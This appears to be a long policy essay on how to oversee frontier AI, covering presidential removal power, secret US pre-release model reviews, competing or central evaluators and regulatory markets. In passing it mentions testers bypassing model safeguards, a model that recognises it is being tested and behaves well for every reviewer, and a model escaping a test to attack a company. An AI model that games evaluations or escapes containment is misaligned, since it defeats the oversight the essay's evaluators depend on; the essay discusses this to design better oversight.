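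Whistleblower protection would help evaluators learn what to ask for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so the law would not clearly protect a researcher who reported the danger to one. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Even then, a researcher who won a case against one frontier company might find that the others didn't want to hire them.

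Rival reviewers are the best protection against a shared outlook, which rules about money and jobs do little to prevent. Texas has a public office that argues for policyholders before the state's insurance regulator, so the regulator doesn't hear only from insurers. An AI body could pay a team of sceptics to challenge its most important findings before it publishes them. The team would need access to the same models and records, which would make a leak more likely. It would also need people who don't expect to work for the body or the companies later, and they may be hard to find in such a small field.

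## Can an expert body stay independent of politicians, and should it?

A compulsory levy could stop AI companies from cutting off an expert body's funding, but it wouldn't stop a president from dismissing the experts. On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) treats the post as a warning and points out that since June the president has controlled every federal agency except the central bank. Senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and John Thune have proposed new AI offices, but the president could fire the head of any of these offices.

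### Why Congress protected some officials

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police business. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", not for a disagreement over policy. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms and have similar protection, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

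The theory is that experts need protection from political pressure. Members with long terms have time to learn a difficult subject, and members who can't lose their jobs over a finding have less reason to change it. Presidents also face elections, and a cut in interest rates can make voters richer before polling day but cause inflation afterwards. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. The lower inflation may be partly because countries more opposed to inflation are also more willing to make their central banks independent.

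A president might similarly want a popular AI model on sale before an election and worry less about harm that would come later. But the public would find it hard to tell whether AI experts insulated from politicians were doing their job, whereas anyone can check whether a central bank has kept inflation near its target.

Even protected agencies were never fully independent of presidents, who usually choose the chair and can influence an agency through its budget. The FTC's priorities changed with each administration.

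### Slaughter and Cook

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of doing their jobs badly. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against Franklin Roosevelt for firing an FTC commissioner.

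On 29 June 2026 the justices overruled that case by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes roughly this argument:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.
3. A president can't answer for officials he has no power to remove.
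4. So the president must be able to remove the commissioners at will.

Roberts thought this also served voters, who would know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He denied that making an agency independent leads to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because officials freed from the president often just become more obedient to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent defended the old design, which Congress had intended to keep presidents from using expert agencies to punish enemies or reward friends. She argued that the other safeguards become ineffective without protection from dismissal. A president can cut a seven-year term short, or get round a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party. Trump left the two Democratic seats empty, and Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that only Republicans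 remained on the commission.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the Federal Reserve's protection. Trump had tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority required him to give her notice and a chance to respond before removing her. The justices did not decide whether he had good cause. The majority upheld the protection because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept at a distance from politicians.

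An AI regulator could hardly point to such a predecessor. If it made rules or issued licences, it would be doing what the FTC does, and the president could almost certainly fire its members at will. But the Court left room for bodies that hold no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own work, and cited an earlier distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An institute that tested models and reported to Congress might therefore have members who are protected from removal at will. The existing US centre does not qualify because it is part of the Commerce Department. The law firm Paul Weiss adds that the ruling does not settle how freely presidents can remove lower officials and civil servants, who would include most of the people who run tests.

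This legal line is close to a sensible one. Roberts makes a good case that someone voters can remove should decide how much risk the country accepts. But the result of a hacking test doesn't depend on who won an election, so the case for insulation from politicians is strongest for the people who run such tests and publish what they find.

### How the United States began reviewing models

The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it began reviewing new models. In February 2026, according to the R Street Institute, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company, and Anthropic went to court.

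Trump then put off signing an order on voluntary reporting of advanced models, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials base the threshold on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

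On 10 June Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance.

Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The department had most likely used a kind of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access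 to an AI model before. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted it too.

The two sides disagree about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of them before the launch, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them.

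On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI added that such a process should not "become the long-term default", the consultancy RANE (2026) reports.

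Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. Lutnick explained the decision by saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (quoted in Bove, 2026). A tester could check whether the new safeguards worked, but would struggle to measure alignment with US interests.

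In August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI framework, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. The government reached an agreement with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It also handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On 30 October officials refused to release any of another 30 records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on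 Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But Protect Democracy also asked which companies were trusted partners and what legal authority the government was relying on. Disclosing the legal authority seems unlikely to help attackers.

### What part did experts play?

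The June order gives technical specialists some influence, since somebody has to design the NSA's classified tests and the agency employs many experts in breaking into computers. The director of NIST, which contains the civilian AI testers, has only a consulting role. Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that no technical expert outside the executive branch oversees the process.

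Experts' part in the export order is even less clear. A private company's demonstration seems to have prompted it, and neither side's account, as Rozenshtein reports it, mentions a finding by the government's own testers. Officials may have checked the demonstration carefully in private. On the public evidence, though, the order was top-down but not clearly expert-led, so we can learn little from its faults about how a body of experts would have handled the same warning. They better illustrate what can happen when a government has the power to stop a model but has never published a standard for using that power.

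Secrecy also weakens Roberts's argument about accountability. Americans know who is responsible for the withdrawal of Fable, but they can't tell whether the decision deserves blame or thanks because they have seen neither the test results nor the threshold.

### The power to stop a model

Besides the usual worry that a licensing body will make honest mistakes, there is a worry that whoever controls it will use it for something other than safety. If a month's delay would cost a company $500 million, it has a reason to accept any condition that costs less, even one unrelated to safety. It may also decide not to sue, since it will need approval for its next model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could begin by extracting concessions that serve the public and later use the same leverage to restrict speech.

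A government could also favour its friends or keep access to a model for itself. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and under the June order officials help decide who gets it. As long as the list of trusted partners is secret, outsiders can't check whether the partners are hospitals and power companies or the president's friends.

Groups with very different politics concluded that the voluntary system was effectively compulsory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it "voluntary" in name only, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described it as preapproval in practice.

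It is harder to say whether the administration was punishing Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it was, given the earlier feud. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order. But the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and the original warning reportedly came from a company that had invested in Anthropic. Claims of political punishment should meet the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for claims of industry capture, and this evidence falls short. But without a published threshold, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the company had been singled out.

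Supporters of a public power to block reply that companies already have this power. Anthropic alone chose which organisations got Mythos Preview in April, and so which ones could start repairing their software first. It also decided that the Pentagon could not use its models for certain purposes. Many people will approve of both decisions, but no voter could have reversed them. Companies' internal checks can also fail. Gadinis cites OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to control the chief executive but failed when it tried.

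The reply shows that keeping the government out doesn't get rid of the power, but it doesn't show that the power is as dangerous in a company's hands as in a government's. A customer whom Anthropic turns away can go to OpenAI, at least when the two companies' models are about equally good, but a government can cut that customer off from every company at once, and it also has police and tax inspectors.

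A government can, however, accept legal limits that a company would not impose on itself. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process for any power to switch models off. Amodei's essay asked for third-party assessment and protection against "political favoritism". In June, a rule requiring officials to run the same test on every model of similar ability before restricting one of them would have settled the dispute over whether GPT-5.5 had the same weaknesses. In a real emergency, officials could restrict the first model for a few days while they tested the others.

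### The accounting model

Gadinis would avoid the president's power to dismiss officials by not creating a federal regulator. His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. Accountants' professional bodies founded its predecessor in London in 1973, and it operated as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless the organisation changed. In 2001 a new structure separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but, in Gadinis's account, over nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

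A similar board for AI would set out what developers must do before and after releasing a model, and independent auditors would check whether they had done it. The board could start from the safety frameworks and test results that developers already publish. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* makes a related proposal, because audits are no better than the standards they apply and industry-led standards lack credibility. The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, works under a separate oversight board whose job is to protect the public interest (IAASB, 2026).

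The design is better than the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, because governments would have a say in who sits on the board. A president also couldn't fire the board's members. But a private board can't order a company to do anything. Accounting standards bind companies because governments require them, and in the United States they are enforced by the SEC, whose members the president can now dismiss. An AI board could set honest standards, and a president could still choose not to enforce them, or enforce them only against companies he disliked.

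The accounting board has not escaped politics either. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments pressed it to relax its rules on how banks value their assets, and it did so within days, without its usual consultation. More recently, the SEC's chair, a Trump appointee, said the board's standards must not be "a backdoor to achieve political or social agendas". Treasury Today reports that he also told the foundation where its funding should go.

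Speed would also be a problem. The board's standard on insurance contracts took about 20 years. A board for AI would have to issue rough standards and revise them several times a year, which would leave less time for public comment.

The drawback of the accounting model is that voters cannot remove the people who set the standards. If the board set a bad standard and a disaster followed, regulators could refuse to reappoint its members, but no election would change the standard. That is tolerable when the board is deciding how to test a model or record an incident, but much less so when it is deciding how many deaths are an acceptable risk. The board could make that decision without stating it, by setting a pass mark in a technical standard.

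### A promise, a foreign body or a treaty

As a simpler remedy, Sunstein, who wants a federal AI commission, suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention and might lose the president support. This option gives up the least accountability, since voters could still hold the president responsible for everything the commission did, but it also offers the least protection. FBI directors have ten-year terms so that they can outlast the president who chose them, yet Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. A promise would be weakest when a finding embarrassed the president, which is when the commission would need it most, and it wouldn't bind the next president.

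An American president can't fire officials at expert bodies in other countries. Gadinis notes that the UK's AI Security Institute received GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal way to defeat its safeguards and published the result. Washington could not have suppressed that finding by firing anyone, but it could cut off the access the institute needs for future tests. The June export order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so by its terms it shut out British testers too. British and European officials also answer to their own politicians. Their decisions can affect Americans, who have no vote in either place, for instance if a company changes a model worldwide to satisfy the EU.

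International oversight would spread control among governments so that no single government could dismiss the experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards (2024)* compares three groups that could set standards: the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul, those countries plus China, and a group open to all countries. A wider group is harder for one country to control, but its members are less likely to agree on what to test or to trust each other with the results.

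An international body would be the hardest for voters to hold to account. They would have to persuade their own government, which would then have to persuade others. Powerful member states can force changes faster. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the international body that inspects chemical weapons, in the middle of his term. The next year a tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then the organisation had a new head.

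## Is one central body better than many separate ones?

José Bustani's opponents changed the leadership of the chemical-weapons inspectorate by removing him as its head. If several bodies checked frontier AI, a president or a company would have to win over more people to get a favourable decision. A single body may also make worse decisions, even if its staff are honest, because it lacks knowledge that other people have or has no competitors. Supporters of a single body reply that with several overseers, a dangerous model may need to get past only the weakest.

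### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For instance, a shipper who knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty can find cargo to fill it. A planning office can't gather such facts in time to use them. Many of them "cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians have to group together things that differ in ways that matter.

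Markets can use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and each manufacturer decides where to use less of it without needing to know why the price rose.

Some knowledge about AI is similarly dispersed. A nurse may know that the night shift accepts a chatbot's advice on doses without checking it, and a central body might never find out. But knowing whether a model can break into a well-defended network is closer to scientific knowledge, which Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command, though someone still has to choose them. His argument is therefore a good reason to leave many decisions about using AI to people close to the work, but a weak objection to a central body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

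Hayek was also writing about how to run a whole economy, a much bigger job than inspecting a few companies. And his alternative to planning relies on prices, which usually leave out harm to bystanders. When a developer takes risks with other people's safety, no price rises to show it, the way the price of tin rises when tin is scarce. Incident reports could provide some of that information, but somebody has to collect them.

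Leaving AI to the market may not keep knowledge dispersed either. In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, the economist Daron Acemoglu pointed out that the leading AI companies are in the business of centralising information, and that much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. He concluded that decentralisation may now need regulation. Hayek described handing planning to organised industries as monopoly, so his argument gives little support to a standards body run by the leading AI companies.

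In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes what happens when governments act on simplified knowledge. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and harvest. The first crop did well, but later ones often grew badly, partly because clearing the undergrowth had damaged the soil. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved millions of rural people into planned villages, often by force, and disrupted farming that had depended on the villagers' knowledge of their local land. Scott says that officials wanted "legibility", so they made a forest or a population simple enough to manage from an office, and lost what had made it work.

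James C. Scott blamed the worst disasters of state planning on a combination of simplification, excessive faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. An AI regulator in a democracy wouldn't meet all of these conditions, but it would still need simplified measures, such as test scores. If a licence depended on one body's test, every developer would train its models to pass that test, and a danger it didn't cover could go unnoticed across the whole industry. Separate bodies with different tests would make this less likely. But Scott thought big business simplified the world as much as governments did, so he was not arguing for leaving things to companies.

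### Experts without rivals

The economist Roger Koppl thinks experts are more likely to fail when they have a monopoly. In *Public health and expert failure* (2021), he defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, and sorts arrangements by whether the experts compete and whether they decide or only advise.

| | Experts have a monopoly | Experts compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts decide** | Highest chance of failure, as with central banks | In between, as with schools chosen by parents with vouchers |
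| **Experts only advise** | In between, as with a state-enforced religion | Lowest chance of failure, as with consumer magazines |

A single agency that licensed AI models would be in the top left corner. The UK's AI Security Institute is nearer the bottom right because it can't block a model and isn't the only evaluator.

In Koppl's account, honest experts can bias their findings without intending to. An economist often looks hard for mistakes when a result is surprising, but checks less carefully when it is expected. A rival who expected the opposite result would check the parts that the first economist skipped.

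Competition among experts can fail if they depend on one customer. Koppl gives the example of a private DNA laboratory in the Duke University rape case, which withheld evidence helpful to the defence because the prosecutor who had hired it wanted the evidence hidden. AI evaluators could face similar pressure, since only a few companies build frontier models.

Koppl applies his theory to SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies. During the 2009 flu pandemic, SAGE reviewed models from three independent groups and told ministers how uncertain the models were. By 2020 the government described SAGE's role as providing "unified scientific advice". Koppl thinks SAGE gave too little weight to the economic costs of lockdowns, partly because its core group lacked economists.

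His remedy is to create competition inside SAGE. He would set up three separate teams, bring in more disciplines, appoint a "red team" to attack the emerging consensus, and let people with conflicting interests share control of appointments. He chose three teams because, in an experiment he and colleagues reported in 2008, extra opinions helped only once there were three, and a fourth added nothing.

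Houston's crime laboratory shows how a single body can improve. After years of very bad forensic work, the city took the laboratory away from the police in 2012 and gave it an independent board. The laboratory now secretly mixes fake cases in with real ones to test its analysts. An AI body could do the same by secretly giving its testers some models with a known dangerous ability and some harmless ones. This would provide direct evidence of how often the testers miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

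The evidence for Koppl's theory is weaker than his table suggests. He admits that SAGE's failures are hard to document, and he identifies only one unambiguous case. He puts central banks in his worst category, yet inflation has been lower where they are more independent. This doesn't refute Koppl, because it compares independent central banks with politically controlled monopolies. His warning applies better to an AI regulator, whose results would be harder to check than a central bank's.

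### Three reviewers and one model

How much rival reviewers help depends on how a government combines their answers. Suppose three reviewers each clear 10% of dangerous models and block 10% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for release | Dangerous models wrongly cleared | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 0.1% | 27.1% |
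| Three reviewers, majority vote | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |

If three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a model, and each has a veto, a dangerous model gets through only if all three miss the danger (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%). But a safe model gets through only if all three judge it correctly (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%), so the reviewers block 27.1% of safe models. If the majority decides instead, the decision is wrong 2.8% of the time, because either exactly two reviewers are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three are (0.1%).

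Majority voting wrongly clears fewer dangerous models than a single reviewer does, and wrongly blocks fewer safe ones. Whether a veto is better still depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. Compared with majority voting, a veto would prevent about 0.5 wrong clearances on average but cause about 240 more wrong blocks. The veto is worth having only if a wrong clearance does more than about 440 times as much harm as a wrong block. That could be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but probably not of one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

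All of these gains depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If they are always right or wrong together, both error rates return to 10% under every rule. Real reviewers would probably fall in between. Suppose 5% of dangerous models have a feature that fools all three reviewers, whose other mistakes are independent. The veto rule would then clear about 5% of dangerous models, 50 times as many as with full independence, and hiring ten more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

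AI evaluators could easily share blind spots. They use many of the same tests and often have similar training, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well for all of them. Koppl would keep teams from working together, so that a shared mistake doesn't look like a consensus. Giving the teams different methods would also help. One could test the model's behaviour, another could look inside the model, and a third could read the company's records.

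### Doubts from people who fear advanced AI

Some people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic also distrust central control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism" (constant invention, competition and correction) and "stasis" (stability and control). Toner doesn't think AI safety inherently favours stasis, but she thinks some of its popular proposals do. Her examples include licences for training frontier models and the assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one.

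Toner particularly dislikes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. He argues that if one is a "black ball", an invention that would destroy civilisation, preventing disaster might require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Toner replies that many dangerous inventions are probably grey, meaning that their risk depends partly on how society prepares. If governments treated them all as black, people would suffer the harms of central control even where it wasn't needed.

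Toner accepts that AI could itself end a dynamic future by killing people, taking power from them, or helping a few people seize it. She therefore favours policies that help people criticise and correct one another, such as transparency rules, whistleblower protection and outside audits. She also supports some obstacles to openly releasing frontier models.

She admits that she doesn't really have solutions, and her essay wouldn't help a minister decide how to vote on a licensing bill. But she does identify an easily overlooked risk, which is that a body powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe may also be able to stop people from correcting its mistakes.

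In the post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, describes the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, keeping research secret, and favouring people worried about AI for jobs and grants. Most groups seeking change do some of this, but he thinks this community does more, partly because many of its members believe everyone else will act too late.

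Outsiders can't check people's motives, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. If members of the safety community ran a central AI body, its opponents might therefore distrust even its accurate findings. Ngo recommends more work on informing the public and preventing concentrations of power. He also thinks decision-makers' competence is becoming more important than whether they are already worried about AI.

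Ngo's claim is plausible, but he gives examples without measuring how this community compares with others, such as environmental groups. One reader objected that AI safety would become politically divisive in America anyway because of the country's electoral system. If that is right, sharing power among several bodies wouldn't prevent this, but either side would gain less by taking control of one of them.

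### What if no gatekeeper can hold the line?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, neither one central body nor many separate ones could keep dangerous abilities away from everyone. The researchers want many kinds of defence and think resilience, which they call the most neglected kind, must become central.

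Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with offline backups can keep treating patients after an attack on its computers, and a city that monitors its sewage for viruses can detect an outbreak sooner. Thousands of organisations have to do this work, and each knows its own weak points better than a central office could. Hayek's argument therefore applies more directly to resilience than to testing models.

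Suppose attackers launch 100 attacks a year, each causing $100 million of damage, and 40 of them use models a regulator can't reach. A regulator that stopped the other 60 would still leave $4 billion of damage. Preparation that halved the damage from each attack would prevent $2 billion of that, and it would work whichever model the attackers used.

Kapoor and his colleagues also believe that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, which would give society some time to prepare. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet. But attackers can adopt a new model faster than a hospital can replace its computers. Resilience is also much less useful when recovery is impossible, as it might be if people permanently lost control of AI. Resilience strengthens the case against relying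 on a single gatekeeper, but testing is still needed because hospitals and banks prepare better when someone tells them what the newest models can do.

### Private overseers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. A government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which would encourage them to find better ways of checking AI, including by using AI.

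Dean Ball adapted the idea. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes it voluntary:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose one of them, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its users cause by misusing its models.
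4. The developer loses that protection if it breaks the standards, or if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission regularly reviews the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

The protection wouldn't cover harm that a developer itself causes, for example when a model escapes from a test and attacks another company. Ball suggests lawmakers could also limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

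Ball prefers this to a central regulator partly because he worries about capture, and not only by AI companies. Lawyers, teachers and doctors all have reasons to slow down AI that competes with them, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby. He also expects governments to underfund a regulator and to be slow to adopt the technology it needs.

Developers may choose the most lenient overseer. In the three-reviewer example, if a developer can keep looking until one reviewer says yes, reviewers wrongly clear 27.1% of dangerous models (last row of the table). Oversight by competing reviewers would then be worse than oversight by a single reviewer, even if every reviewer were honest.

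Ball's safeguard is a collective penalty in which all of a lax overseer's clients lose their legal protection if it loses its licence. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax overseers, but the penalty has to be large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from leniency. Suppose a lenient overseer lets a company earn an extra $300 million by launching early. If the overseer has a 1% chance of losing its licence, and the company would lose $10 billion without protection, the expected penalty is only $100 million. The company would still choose the lenient overseer unless the chance of revocation rose above 3%.

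The penalty also becomes less credible as an overseer grows, because a commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certifies half the industry. Doing so would expose careful companies as well as careless ones. Assigning overseers at random, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from shopping around, but it would also remove the reward for attracting customers, which is supposed to drive overseers to improve. A government could instead reward overseers for finding problems that others had missed, and check their work with planted cases like Houston's.

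### What one body does better

One careless developer can harm everyone. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that could start a pandemic, and each has a 2% chance of releasing it without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is about 18%. A voluntary system may help careful developers while the most careless one stays out. Ball thinks ordinary liability would still restrain a developer that doesn't join, but liability offers little protection if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

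This is a strong argument for a minimum rule that binds every developer, but one body doesn't have to do all the inspecting. In Britain, for example, national food-hygiene rules apply to every restaurant, while local councils do most of the inspections.

Secrecy is a better argument for a single inspector. If a test reveals how to make a virus more dangerous, each organisation that knows the result could leak it. If five organisations each have a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is nearly 10%. Someone also needs to see every company's findings to notice that, say, three models have the same hidden flaw.

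But if only one organisation sees the evidence, nobody else can check its conclusions. Governments can give a second team access under the same security rules. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside specialists, Team B, study its classified evidence on Soviet forces. The organisers had chosen people known for their hawkish views, and the team's report was more alarming than the agency's. Much of it turned out to be exaggerated. A rival team can therefore work with secret evidence, but it adds little if its members have already made up their minds.

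Scarce talent may be the best practical reason for centralisation. Skilled staff spent five months building the Zero Energy network. If a country has 60 people who can do such work and spreads them across six bodies, each body may be too small to build a good test. The bodies could share one test network, but then its flaws would affect all of their tests. So a government with few specialists may have to choose between one good test and several weaker but more independent ones.

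Against this, the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* argues that central projects try fewer approaches at once and that their failures are total. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that governments have only one chance to get AI rules right. Early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers, but later rules could correct that mistake. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to keep collecting evidence and revising their rules, though they concede that institutions tend to leave old rules in place. Even a regulator that learns well usually tries one rule at a time, whereas several bodies can try different rules and compare the results.

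### Local bodies and national limits

The Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists with an interest in philosophy, is enthusiastic about decentralisation but critical of some versions of it. Its *When Decentralization Fails* argues against activists who want affected communities, rather than companies or expert regulators, to govern AI. It objects that nobody has defined which communities would count or how to weigh their competing interests. It adds that the people who come to meetings are often activists and professionals, so a well-organised minority could take over. Somebody would also have to pay for computers, set common standards and settle disputes, and small communities lack the money and legal authority for this.

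These are good objections to replacing central institutions altogether, but weaker ones to consulting communities, since the essay acknowledges that a content moderator in Kenya may know things about the work that an American researcher doesn't.

The Cosmos Institute prefers overlapping institutions, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations have long shared out the water in each canal, while a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them. For AI, cancer doctors could set rules for its use in cancer care, and insurers could charge more to clinics that ignored those rules. One or more states would still need to coordinate the security of model weights and limits on dangerous abilities.

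This division fits the evidence on dispersed knowledge well, but it gives the most power over each use of AI to the people AI may replace. Lawyers know more about bad legal advice than a central office does, but they lose business when clients get good advice from a chatbot. Ball fears that such professions would lobby a central regulator, but under the Cosmos Institute's plan some of them would do the regulating themselves. Patients, clients and other customers would need a way to challenge a profession's decision, perhaps before a national body with no stake in the business. That body could also test models for dangers that affect every profession.

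## What say should the public have?

A patient who challenges her doctors' rules for using AI may lose the argument about medicine and still ask why doctors should make the rules. Her question relies on a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) between theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, and practical authority, which gives them reasons to do something. A doctor making a diagnosis has the first kind, and a government setting a speed limit has the second. An AI body that only publishes test results needs theoretical authority, but one that can recall a model needs practical authority as well.

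### Knowing best and being boss

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what a government should do. He denies that this gives them any right to rule, and calls the mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". Even an excellent surgeon needs the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. His argument goes roughly like this:

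1. Nobody may force others to obey without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.
2. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts on political questions are.
3. So knowing best doesn't justify forcing others to obey, even when the expert really does know best.

Estlund compares this to religion. Even if one church were right about God's will, it couldn't fairly force its doctrine on people who doubt it. Mulligan objects that such a strict test would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. Estlund thinks democracy passes because it doesn't require people to agree on who the experts are.

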